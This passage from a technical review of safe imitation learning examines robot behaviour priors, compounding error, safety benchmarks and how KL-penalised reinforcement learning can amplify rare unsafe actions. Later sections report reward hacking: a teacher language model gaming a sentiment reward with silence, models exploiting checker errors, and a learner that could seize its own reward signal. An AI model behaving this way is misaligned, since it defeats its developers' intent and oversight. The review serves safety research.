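The score is zero for a straight path at constant speed. When the VLA π0.5 received unfamiliar inputs, often after an unexpected collision, its paths curved sharply and repeated samples produced widely varying actions. The score identified failing rollouts well before they ended and performed about as well as or better than detectors that need extra training or repeated sampling. The score also rises in familiar states where more than one action is reasonable, such as when a gripper is about to close on a mug, so a high score does not necessarily indicate danger.

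*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) likewise found that latent actions were more dispersed in failed rollouts than in successful ones. The failed rollouts came from a partly trained policy and the successful ones from a policy with more training, so the difference may reflect the amount of training as much as failure.

None of this work measures how much density a policy trained on safe data gives to actions labelled unsafe, so it neither confirms nor refutes Slack and colleagues' result. The scattered samples suggest a different problem, in which the policy spreads its probability widely instead of concentrating it on a wrong action. In the original box, with walls 3 cm away, increasing the prior's standard deviation from 1 cm to 3 cm lowers its peak density from 0.40 to 0.13 per centimetre. It also raises the chance of touching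 a wall from 0.27% to 32%.

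## What happens in states that safe demonstrations do not cover

A robot can reach an unfamiliar state even if its surroundings haven't changed. Each action affects what the robot sees next, so a policy that acts slightly differently from the demonstrator soon receives images that no demonstration contains, and it has to choose its next action based on them.

To see this in the box, split the lift into many small steps and let $x$ be the gripper's sideways offset in centimetres. The demonstrator stays exactly at $x = 0$. The learned policy has a small flaw and moves 0.1 cm to the right at every step. It also reacts to any offset by moving a further $kx$, so

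$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1 + k x_t.$$

The log contains no information about $k$, because $kx$ is zero in every recorded state. If there is a wall at 3 cm, whether the robot hits it depends on $k$.

| Reaction to an offset | $k$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects half of it | −0.5 | The offset settles at 0.2 cm |
| Ignores it | 0 | The gripper reaches the wall after 30 steps |
| Adds a fifth to it | 0.2 | The gripper reaches the wall after 11 steps |

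All three policies make the same 0.1 cm error on the demonstrations, so they have the same training loss. Real operators wobble a little, so a real log contains some information about $k$, but mostly for small offsets. *Compounding error* is the growth of small errors into large departures from the demonstrated path.

### Near-misses contain the recoveries

To learn a good value of $k$, a policy needs examples of the gripper returning from an offset, and those come from lifts that went slightly wrong. Suppose the gripper stays within 1 cm of the centre in 90 of 100 lifts. In six it drifts past 2 cm and returns without contact, and in four it brushes the wall and returns. Removing the four lifts with contact leaves six examples of a return from beyond 2 cm. Also removing every lift that came within 1 cm of the wall leaves none. This stricter filter produces a cleaner log, but the policy then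 has to extrapolate when the gripper is near the wall.

Filtering out single steps loses less useful data than filtering out whole rollouts. Slack and colleagues removed only the unsafe steps, so the moves away from the wall could stay in the data if the rollout eventually succeeded. The last move before contact could also stay, provided the arm was not yet touching anything.

Keeping near-misses has a cost too, because the prior then also learns the drift towards the wall.

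### Exponential error with continuous actions

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that compounding error can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even in systems that appear to tolerate errors. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each from a deterministic expert. It does not know the dynamics, the rule $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ that turns a state $x_t$ and an action $u_t$ into the next state, and it cannot consult the expert or test actions after seeing the demonstrations.

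A forgiving system here is one with *exponential incremental stability*. If the system runs twice, with different starting states and actions, the gap between the two runs satisfies

$$\lVert x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1} \rVert \leq C\rho^t \lVert x_1 - x'_1 \rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k} \lVert u_k - u'_k \rVert,$$

with $C \geq 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Old disturbances therefore fade. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a 1 cm push shrinks to at most 0.35 cm after ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the system has this property both when left alone and under the expert's control, and that the expert and the dynamics are smooth.

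They then construct a family of problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to the order of $\epsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as $n$ grows. But if the learner returns a "simple" policy, then on at least one problem in the family its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least

$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

A simple policy depends only on the current state. Its average action is a smooth function of that state, with slope at most $L$ and curvature limited by $M$, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. A Gaussian policy with a fixed width is one example. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200, although the second term in the minimum caps the growth. If $\epsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, making a task 100 steps longer requires about 130 times as many demonstrations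 to keep the uncapped bound the same.

This result holds for any training algorithm, including cloning and offline reinforcement learning with known costs, as long as the final policy is simple.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that produce identical demonstrations. A learner that copies the experts on the demonstrated states still has to choose a reaction $a$ to deviations in a direction that the demonstrations never explore. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies such a deviation by $1.5 + a$ in one system and by $a - 0.875$ in the other. Choosing $a = -1.5$ removes the deviation immediately in the first system but multiplies its size by 2.375 at every step in the second. Even the best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, multiplies the size by about 1.19 at every step in both systems, so no choice makes deviations shrink in both.

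Both systems would settle down if the learner did nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. In simulations of the hard system, random actions did better over long runs than every learned policy that Simchowitz and colleagues tested. The cloned policy also performed worse as training went on, even though its loss on held-out demonstrations fell, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the policy was improving.

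Knowing the dynamics would remove the problem, because the learner could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. More complicated policies can also avoid it in this particular construction. However, for some systems that are unstable without the expert's control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $\min\{2^H \epsilon_n, 1\}$ that holds for every policy, including those with memory, provided the state has enough dimensions for the length of the task. Ignoring constants, the bound could reach its cap in ten steps with a training error of 0.001.

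These are worst cases, and a typical robot arm may behave much better. The theorems also measure cost relative to the expert's, not violations. That cost could rise as the gripper approaches the wall, but leaving the demonstrated path can be harmless, as when the gripper drifts into the safe slant.

### Why discrete actions are easier

With discrete actions, a learner can choose the same action as the expert in most states. If it picks a different one with probability 0.0001 at each step, it has at most a 1% chance of leaving the expert's path in 100 steps. In the remaining rollouts, at least 99% of them, the policy's behaviour off that path has no effect. Earlier theoretical work found that total error in this setting grows at most polynomially with task length, and Foster and colleagues showed that log-loss training can remove the dependence on length.

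With continuous actions, a policy that is wrong by a tenth of a millimetre has left the demonstrator's exact path after one step. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that estimates an unknown function from $n$ exact samples. The function is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, and its slope is at most 1. The learner can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$, but its chance of giving exactly the right answer at a new point can remain zero.

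The guarantee from Foster and colleagues is weak for deterministic experts with continuous actions, because two deterministic policies that differ slightly in every state are as far apart in Hellinger distance as two policies with nothing in common. Rounding the motor commands to a grid makes them discrete, but the rounding error can still compound.

### Open-loop chunks and deliberate noise

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning with a smooth policy avoids exponential growth in execution error if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrated states are spread smoothly enough around the usual path. The bound on the error then grows in proportion to the length of the task. In the box, this means recording lifts at many different offsets, so that the data determine $k$.

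A follow-up paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), studies two practical remedies. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the policy looks at the state again. If the system is stable when left alone, sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error. In the hard examples, deviations grow because the policy reacts to them wrongly. It does not react during a chunk, so the deviations have time to fade.

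This case is fairly common in robotics. Many policies output a desired position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. Zhang and colleagues argue that the controller stabilises the combined system that the policy commands.

Stable behaviour can still be unsafe, though, because a robot partway through a chunk of actions cannot respond to a person who reaches into its path. SPiRL's fixed skills have the same weakness.

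The other remedy, which works even if the system is unstable without the expert, is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, and the expert corrects it. If the log stores the action the expert intended instead of the disturbed one, it contains the recovery without the mistake. Noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, is enough for the theorem, so nobody has to run the learned policy and ask the expert to correct it, as earlier methods do. In a simulated running task, large enough noise improved performance about as much as those more elaborate methods.

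Zhang and colleagues point out that even optimal demonstrations may not show the directions in which errors grow fastest. If an operator never drifts, the log contains no examples of how to return, however many lifts it covers. Expert data are ideal for imitating the expert by the usual definition of coverage in reinforcement learning theory, but they can still lead to exponential error.

Deliberate noise is hard to combine with training only on safe demonstrations. In a box with a wall 3 cm away, noise large enough to produce recoveries from 2.5 cm offsets will sometimes push the gripper into the wall. Collecting such data needs a simulator, a soft wall or some tolerance for contact. Filtering out every rollout with contact would then remove some of the recoveries from the largest offsets.

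### Collision-free training in LIBERO-Safety

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested how often policies trained on safe data cause harm. They fine-tuned eight VLAs by cloning on 19,664 simulated demonstrations, none of which contained a collision. A person specified a few key positions for the robot's hand, such as where to grasp and where to place an object, and the motion planner CuRobo filled in a path that touched no obstacle. People then screened the results. The robots started from varied poses and the scenes changed in layout, lighting and texture, so the data were broader than repeated identical lifts.

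The benchmark ends an episode as soon as the robot breaks a safety rule, so every successful episode is also safe. This table compares the success rates of π0.5, the best model overall, in the basic settings and in harder settings that Cui and colleagues withheld from training.

| Task type | Basic setting | Withheld setting | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 78.7% | 35.3% | Object orientations |
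| Working with a person | 84.7% | 83.3% | Wording of the instruction |
| Avoiding objects on a table | 58.0% | 56.7% | Shapes of the obstacles |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55.3% | 51.3% | Hand poses and held objects |

Training on the same safe demonstrations did not produce similar results for every model. An older VLA, OpenVLA, never exceeded 22% in any setting.

Cui and colleagues varied the amount of data for the table's last row, in which the robot must avoid a hand and an object in unfamiliar configurations.

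| | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% |
| π0.5, 500 demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| CuRobo planner | 87.0% | 0% |

Collisions fell by about a fifth with ten times as much data. At the benchmark's usual 150 episodes per setting, that would be roughly 15 collisions instead of 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain in success rate is also small compared with the standard deviation of 6.1 points between training runs. If each further tenfold increase in data removed another fifth of the collisions, reaching a collision rate of 1% would take nearly ten more such increases. The planner's results show that safe paths usually existed, although the planner has an advantage in this comparison because it receives privileged information about the scene.

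With 500 demonstrations, about 39% of episodes failed without any collision. Cui and colleagues found that some robots halted, oscillated until time ran out or got stuck in awkward positions, while others picked up the wrong object. A robot that stops in an unfamiliar state is much safer than one that keeps moving and hits someone's hand, so poor coverage sometimes made the robots less useful rather than less safe. These failures also mean that a low collision rate is partly due to robots that never got past the obstacle.

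Some evidence suggests that the models learned about obstacles rather than just memorising detours. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from the tabletop scenes, π0.5 took a direct path to its target, even though its demonstrations there went around an obstacle. But moving the objects to new positions raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%. Measuring success alone would have missed most of this effect, because the success rate only fell from 58.0% to 56.3%.

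Cui and colleagues trained only on safe demonstrations, so the benchmark cannot show whether unsafe examples would have reduced the remaining collisions.

### Cloning everything or only the safe trajectories

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does include the comparison with unsafe data. Its benchmark covers 38 simulated tasks in which small robots navigate around hazards, keep to a speed limit or drive in traffic. Policies that took different levels of risk generated the data. The paper compares behaviour cloning on every trajectory with behaviour cloning on only those trajectories whose total safety cost stays within a limit.

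"Safe" has a looser meaning here than in the box. With a limit of 20, a trajectory that collects 19 units of cost counts as safe, so this is not strictly safe-only training. The benchmark divides each policy's cost by the limit, so 1 is the highest acceptable value, and averages the results over three limits. It also rescales rewards so that 0 and 1 are roughly the worst and best in the data.

| Task | All data: reward | All data: cost | Safe data: reward | Safe data: cost |
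|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.98 | 3.72 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.97 | 13.10 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Car, reaching a goal (easier version) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Driving, easy road, medium traffic | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Car, circling (harder version) | 0.76 | 6.44 | 0.54 | 3.38 |
| Driving, hard road, sparse traffic | 0.42 | 1.80 | 0.17 | 3.25 |

Cloning exceeded the limit in 31 of the 38 tasks when trained on all the data, and in seven when trained on safe data. Training on safe data gave the lower cost in every task except the one in the last row. It gave lower reward in 32 tasks, equal reward in two and higher reward in four. This agrees with the PARROT result from Slack and colleagues, where discarding unsafe data also helped.

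The amount of reward lost to safety varied a great deal. On the ant task, the safe version lost none, presumably because the log contained plenty of runs that were both fast enough to earn a high reward and slow enough to stay within the speed limit. On the easy road, the safe version earned almost no reward. Its low level of violations may be partly because the car did not get very far, much like the robots that halted in LIBERO-Safety.

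The seven exceptions are the most informative results about coverage. Every trajectory in the safe training data was within the limit, so a policy with an average cost above 1 had, for at least one of the limits, a higher average cost than any trajectory the filter allowed. In the harder circling task, its cost was more than three times the limit. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' own description of the safe version as staying below the limit across all tasks.

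These exceptions could come from compounding error, or from a policy that averages two safe routes and hits the obstacle between them, like the racing driver. The result on the hard road with sparse traffic looks particularly odd, because the same policy type had costs of only 0.40 and 0.22 on hard roads with more traffic.

An average cost below the limit of 1 can also include runs that exceed it. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, reprint the benchmark's results with standard deviations. For an ant that moves in a circle, the safe version's average cost was 0.96, with a standard deviation of 2.67. Costs cannot be negative, so some results must have been several times over the limit.

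Filtering out unsafe behaviour also leaves less data to train on, so the comparison changes two things at once. Most algorithms in the benchmark had lower costs when they trained on more data. The comparison also does not test using unsafe trajectories as examples of what to avoid, which Gong and colleagues found helpful.

### When an obstacle blocks the demonstrated path

*Intervention-Robust VLA* examines the effect of varying safe demonstrations while keeping their number fixed. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer with a real robot arm. Every policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary set of demonstrations, obstacles were visible but never in the way, so the operator always moved straight to the goal. The tests then placed an obstacle on that path.

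Both models hit the obstacle in all 20 test episodes of both tasks. They still completed the task in 30–70% of episodes, and a success filter would have kept those episodes despite the collisions. The collision-free demonstrations had trained the models where to go, but not to change route in response to the obstacle.

Huang and colleagues tried two alternatives, each replacing 150 of the 200 demonstrations. The "diverse" demonstrations followed curved routes or routes shifted to one side, with nothing in the way. In the "avoidance" demonstrations, the operator went over or around an obstacle blocking the route. These are the shares of collision-free episodes for π0.5 on the sponge task.

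| Demonstrations | Familiar obstacles | Unfamiliar obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse routes | 80% | 50% |
| Avoidance | 65% | 35% |

Both are far better than the 0% from ordinary demonstrations, but neither is safe. Surprisingly, the avoidance set did worse, although with 20 episodes per figure the gap is three episodes in each column. Some of the improvement from diverse routes may also be luck, because a robot that has learned several routes will sometimes avoid an obstacle on the straight one by taking another, without having noticed the obstacle.

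Huang and colleagues therefore add a *safety filter*, a separate program that adjusts any action that would bring the robot's hand too close to the obstacle, changing it as little as possible. The filter uses a depth camera to locate the obstacle. With the filter on, no policy collided in these tests, but whether the robot could still complete its task depended on the demonstrations. This table shows the share of episodes in which it completed the task without a collision.

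| Training and deployment | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Diverse routes, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter pushes the robot away from the obstacle, which also takes it off the demonstrated path. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations often failed there. Without the filter, π0.5 completed the sponge task in 30% of episodes, all of them with a collision. With the filter, it completed the task in only 5%. Training on more varied demonstrations gave the policies actions to take in the states the filter led to.

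The variety of demonstrations mattered more than their number. With the total number fixed, results on the sponge task improved as the operator used more ways around the obstacle. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the avoidance and diverse sets still reached 60% and 50%, compared with 5% for ordinary ones. The benefit also carried over between tasks. Combining 100 avoidance demonstrations on the sponge task with 100 ordinary ones on the drawer task raised safe success on the drawer task from 5% to 65%.

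The filter represents the hand and the obstacle as ellipsoids and protects only against contact between those two shapes. It does not protect against a dropped sponge or an elbow that hits a lamp. It also has to detect the obstacle before it can protect against contact with it.

### How far wider coverage helps

Wider coverage can teach a policy to recover from a mistake. Suppose the gripper in the box has drifted to an offset of 2.9 cm, just short of the wall, and the prior adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm to its next move. A prior trained only on straight lifts might continue straight up, with a 46% chance of touching the wall. If the log contains returns from such offsets, and the demonstrator typically halved the offset in one move, the prior's average next move takes the gripper to 1.45 cm and the chance falls to about 6%.

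More recoveries of the same kind would make the aim more accurate but would not remove the 6%, which comes from the width of the distribution. A narrower distribution would reduce it, if the demonstrator's movements were precise enough to justify one.

The recoveries also do not show why the operator turned back. In a new box with the wall at 2 cm, the prior could still aim for a point 1.45 cm from the centre, where the chance of contact would now be 29%. Training on more boxes would help with that change, as more varied obstacles might have helped in LIBERO-Safety, but the same problem arises with each new kind of hazard.

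Wider coverage also does nothing to stop a downstream learner that controls an invertible prior from choosing a code that leads into the wall.

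## How later reinforcement learning can amplify a small unsafe probability

The probabilities in a behaviour prior describe what an agent does if it samples from the prior. A downstream learner samples from the prior only at first. It then changes its behaviour to get more reward, so a rare action can become common if it leads to higher reward.

This example treats the whole lift out of the box as a single choice. Under the reward in Slack and colleagues' tasks, a lift that scrapes along the wall can total −3 where a clean one totals −4, so scraping has a reward advantage of 1. If a prior trained only on clean lifts gives scraping a probability of 0.001, an agent that kept sampling from this prior would touch the wall about once in a thousand lifts. How often a reinforcement learner touches the wall depends on how developers constrain the learner to stay close to the prior.

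### Codes, limits and cut-offs

The prior constrains the learner least when the learner can choose codes freely, as in PARROT. The 0.001 probability of scraping then affects only how long the learner takes to discover it, which is about a thousand lifts on average if it explores by sampling from the prior, and after that it can scrape on every lift.

A limit on the codes, like the one in SAFER, rules out scraping if its code lies beyond the limit. It fails when the unsafe action's code lies within the limit. For the racing driver, the codes that lead to hitting the obstacle lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and make up 8% of random draws. Discarding every code below −1 or above 1 would raise their share to about 12%.

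Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, narrow the range of codes only near danger, by drawing them from a Gaussian whose width shrinks as the estimated risk of a violation rises. In the box, where the drift equals the code in centimetres, halving the width cuts the chance of touching the wall from 0.27% to about two in a billion. The method stayed within the cost limits on every task they tested. However, it learns to estimate risk from a log that includes unsafe trajectories, which gives it information that a prior trained only on safe data lacks.

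A hard support constraint forbids every action whose probability under the prior falls below a cut-off and lets the learner choose freely among the rest. A cut-off of 0.01 prevents scraping, but a cut-off of 0.0005 lets the learner scrape on every lift, because the constraint does not limit how much an allowed action's probability can grow. If the safe slant also has a probability of 0.001, no cut-off allows it but forbids scraping.

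### The arithmetic of a KL penalty

A KL penalty is softer. The learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much reward each nat of divergence costs. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{prior}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The learner cannot change the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the prior supplies the initial probabilities and the exponentiated reward acts as evidence.

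In the box, that evidence favours scraping. At $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of scraping by $e^{10}$, or about 22,026. The odds rise from 1:999 to about 22:1, a probability of about 96%. The table shows how the result depends on $\beta$ and the prior probability.

| $\beta$ | Starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 0.0007% |
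| 0.2 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The penalty is this weak because it grows only logarithmically as an action's prior probability falls. Making an action certain when its prior probability is 0.001 gives a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.69 units of reward, less than the gain of 1.

For the probability of scraping to stay at or below 0.1% after training at $\beta = 0.1$, it would have to start at about 1 in 22 million or lower. By the $3/n$ rule, it would take about 66 million independent lifts without contact to show that even the demonstrator scraped that rarely.

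A fixed limit on the divergence has a similar weakness. If the starting probability of scraping is 0.001, a limit of 0.1 nats per lift allows scraping up to 3.7% of the time, and a limit of 1 nat allows up to 22%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies language models that exploit mistakes in an automatic checker, points out that the penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction. The final probability of cheating is guaranteed to be small only if the reference policy rarely cheats and the divergence is also small.

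The same formula makes the unsafe action less likely when that action loses reward. If scraping lost one unit of reward instead of gaining one, its odds would fall by a factor of 22,026, but not to zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) argues that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps some probability on bad outputs whenever the prior does, and that reducing that probability any further would lower the penalised return.

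### Close to the imitation, far from the demonstrator

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, by Cohen and colleagues, examines a more basic problem with the penalty. Developers would like to keep the learner close to a trusted demonstrator, but the penalty keeps it close to an imitation of that demonstrator. Cloning makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}})$ small and the penalty makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}})$ small, but neither limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{expert}})$.

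Their proof needs only two actions. Pick any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The demonstrator never scrapes, while the prior and the learner both scrape with probability $\varepsilon/2$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}) = 0, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}) = \ln \frac{1}{1 - \varepsilon/2} \leq \varepsilon, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{expert}}) = \infty.$$

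With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the learner scrapes once in a thousand lifts, exactly as often as the prior, so the infinity overstates the danger here. The proof shows that a guarantee is missing, and harm arises when the learner also has an incentive to scrape more often.

Limiting total variation distance, which Cohen and colleagues also consider, can be worse than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the actions it moved to were under the prior. Under such a limit, the learner raises the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even if the prior copies the demonstrator perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least keeps an action's probability at zero if it is zero under the prior.

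### A first red box

The paper's main theorem is about an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction. This is a Bayesian predictor whose candidate explanations are all possible computer programs, and each program's weight halves for every extra bit of length. Trusted humans choose the first actions, and the imitator learns from them. A reward-seeking learner then takes over, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator.

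According to the theorem, when an event that is easy to describe happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward from then on and diverges little from the imitator. The bound on this divergence depends on the length of the shortest programs that describe the event, the reward, and a number that combines the target reward with the imitator's probability for the history so far. It does not depend on how careful the humans usually are or how long the learner goes on acting.

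Suppose every box in the log is grey. One program always lifts straight up. A slightly longer one lifts straight up until a box is red, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the log equally well, so the data cannot reduce the second program's weight relative to the first. Every program that models the demonstrator has a longer version like this. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the longer versions make up at least roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's posterior weight when the first red box arrives. The learner can then adopt their behaviour while adding only about $\Delta$ bits in total to its KL divergence from the imitator. If $\Delta$ were 100, that would be 69 nats, or 0.007 nats per step over the next 10,000 steps.

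More demonstrations help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a low-divergence, high-reward policy exists, but not that a training algorithm would find it. The result matters for safety only if the learner is capable enough to find such a policy and nearly maximal reward is harmful, as it would be if the agent could seize control of its own reward signal. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and a neural network may rule out possibilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would not. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results,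 although they argue that a failure in such a careful reasoner should worry developers whose systems are becoming more careful.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusted the teacher's side. The reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, which another model scored from 0 to 1.

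Mixtral was the prior, and each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A constant penalty per token proved hard to tune, so the researchers instead built a hard cap into the policy, which limited total divergence to either 10 or 20 nats per episode. They kept three runs at each cap and discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had not learned to earn much reward.

The teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and short turns left room for more turns. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once silence was the pattern, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

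With longer episodes and the same caps, empty turns were about as frequent with the 10-nat cap and more frequent with the 20-nat cap, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token. A robot whose divergence comes from a single switch to a bad habit could look equally harmless on a per-step average.

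They also doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, the share that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, although they could not measure this directly.

The harm here was mild, and scoring empty replies at zero might have prevented it. The experiment also does not test the theory's step that high-reward policies are simple in general. Silence is simple and probably close to the best behaviour for this reward, but being the best is not what makes it simple. The experiment does show that a learner can shift a prior towards behaviour that the prior rarely produced, within a fairly tight KL limit.

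The finding may apply to fewer language models than it once did. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading models used a KL penalty, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs that dropped the penalty. The paper calls it "a last-resort hedge", because limiting how far a policy moves does not repair a faulty reward.

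### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of prior, which withholds probability when it is uncertain. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

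Here is how that would work in the box with two plausible models:

| | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lift | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Safe slant | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Press against the wall | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that trusted both models equally would press with probability 0.05, and a learner could amplify that.

If the cautious imitator keeps the demonstrator's true policy among its models, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A learner then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it does from the demonstrator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never presses, a learner with finite divergence from the imitator cannot press either.

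Someone has to answer when the imitator asks for help. In a toy example from the 2021 paper, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked for help 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Only about three eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked for help with about 4% of client requests. The paper also proves that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero over time. The proof bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities, but in this example, with equal initial weights on the models, the bound is above $10^{50}$, which is too large to give a useful guarantee for 32,768 steps.

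The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models, which the 2021 paper concedes is often unrealistic. Nobody has a practical version for large neural networks. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss an important possibility.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm must either keep querying its mentor or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, both the rate of queries and the algorithm's regret can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the second result to agents that must also earn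 a high reward.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of Cohen and colleagues' paper raised another drawback. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something the demonstrator couldn't. Another argued that people can often judge an outcome, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have taken the steps towards it. The same problem affects the safe slant in the table, which the imitator gives zero probability as soon as one plausible model does.

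### When staying close to the data helps

Even an imperfect constraint that keeps the learner close to the prior can be much better than none. A learner that works from a log has to estimate the value of actions that the log does not contain, and those estimates can be far too high. Staying close to the prior makes the learner less likely to act on them. Amplification also requires the unsafe action to earn more than the safe one. If the two earn the same, the best policy under a KL penalty leaves the odds of the unsafe action unchanged, and if the unsafe action earns less, its odds fall.

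Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of relaxing the KL penalty also depends on how errors in the reward are distributed. If very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily good by the true standard. If large errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the prior. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which is encouraging but offers little reassurance in the box, where the reward leaves out the wall altogether.

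In Safe-Support Q-Learning, Lim and colleagues try to learn without visiting any unsafe state by keeping the policy close to a safe one. The method first estimates $Q(s,a)$, the reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then derives a policy proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. This is the KL formula with future reward in place of immediate reward and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The behaviour policy $\tilde\pi_b$ comes either from a hand-made controller or from maximum-likelihood training on safe data.

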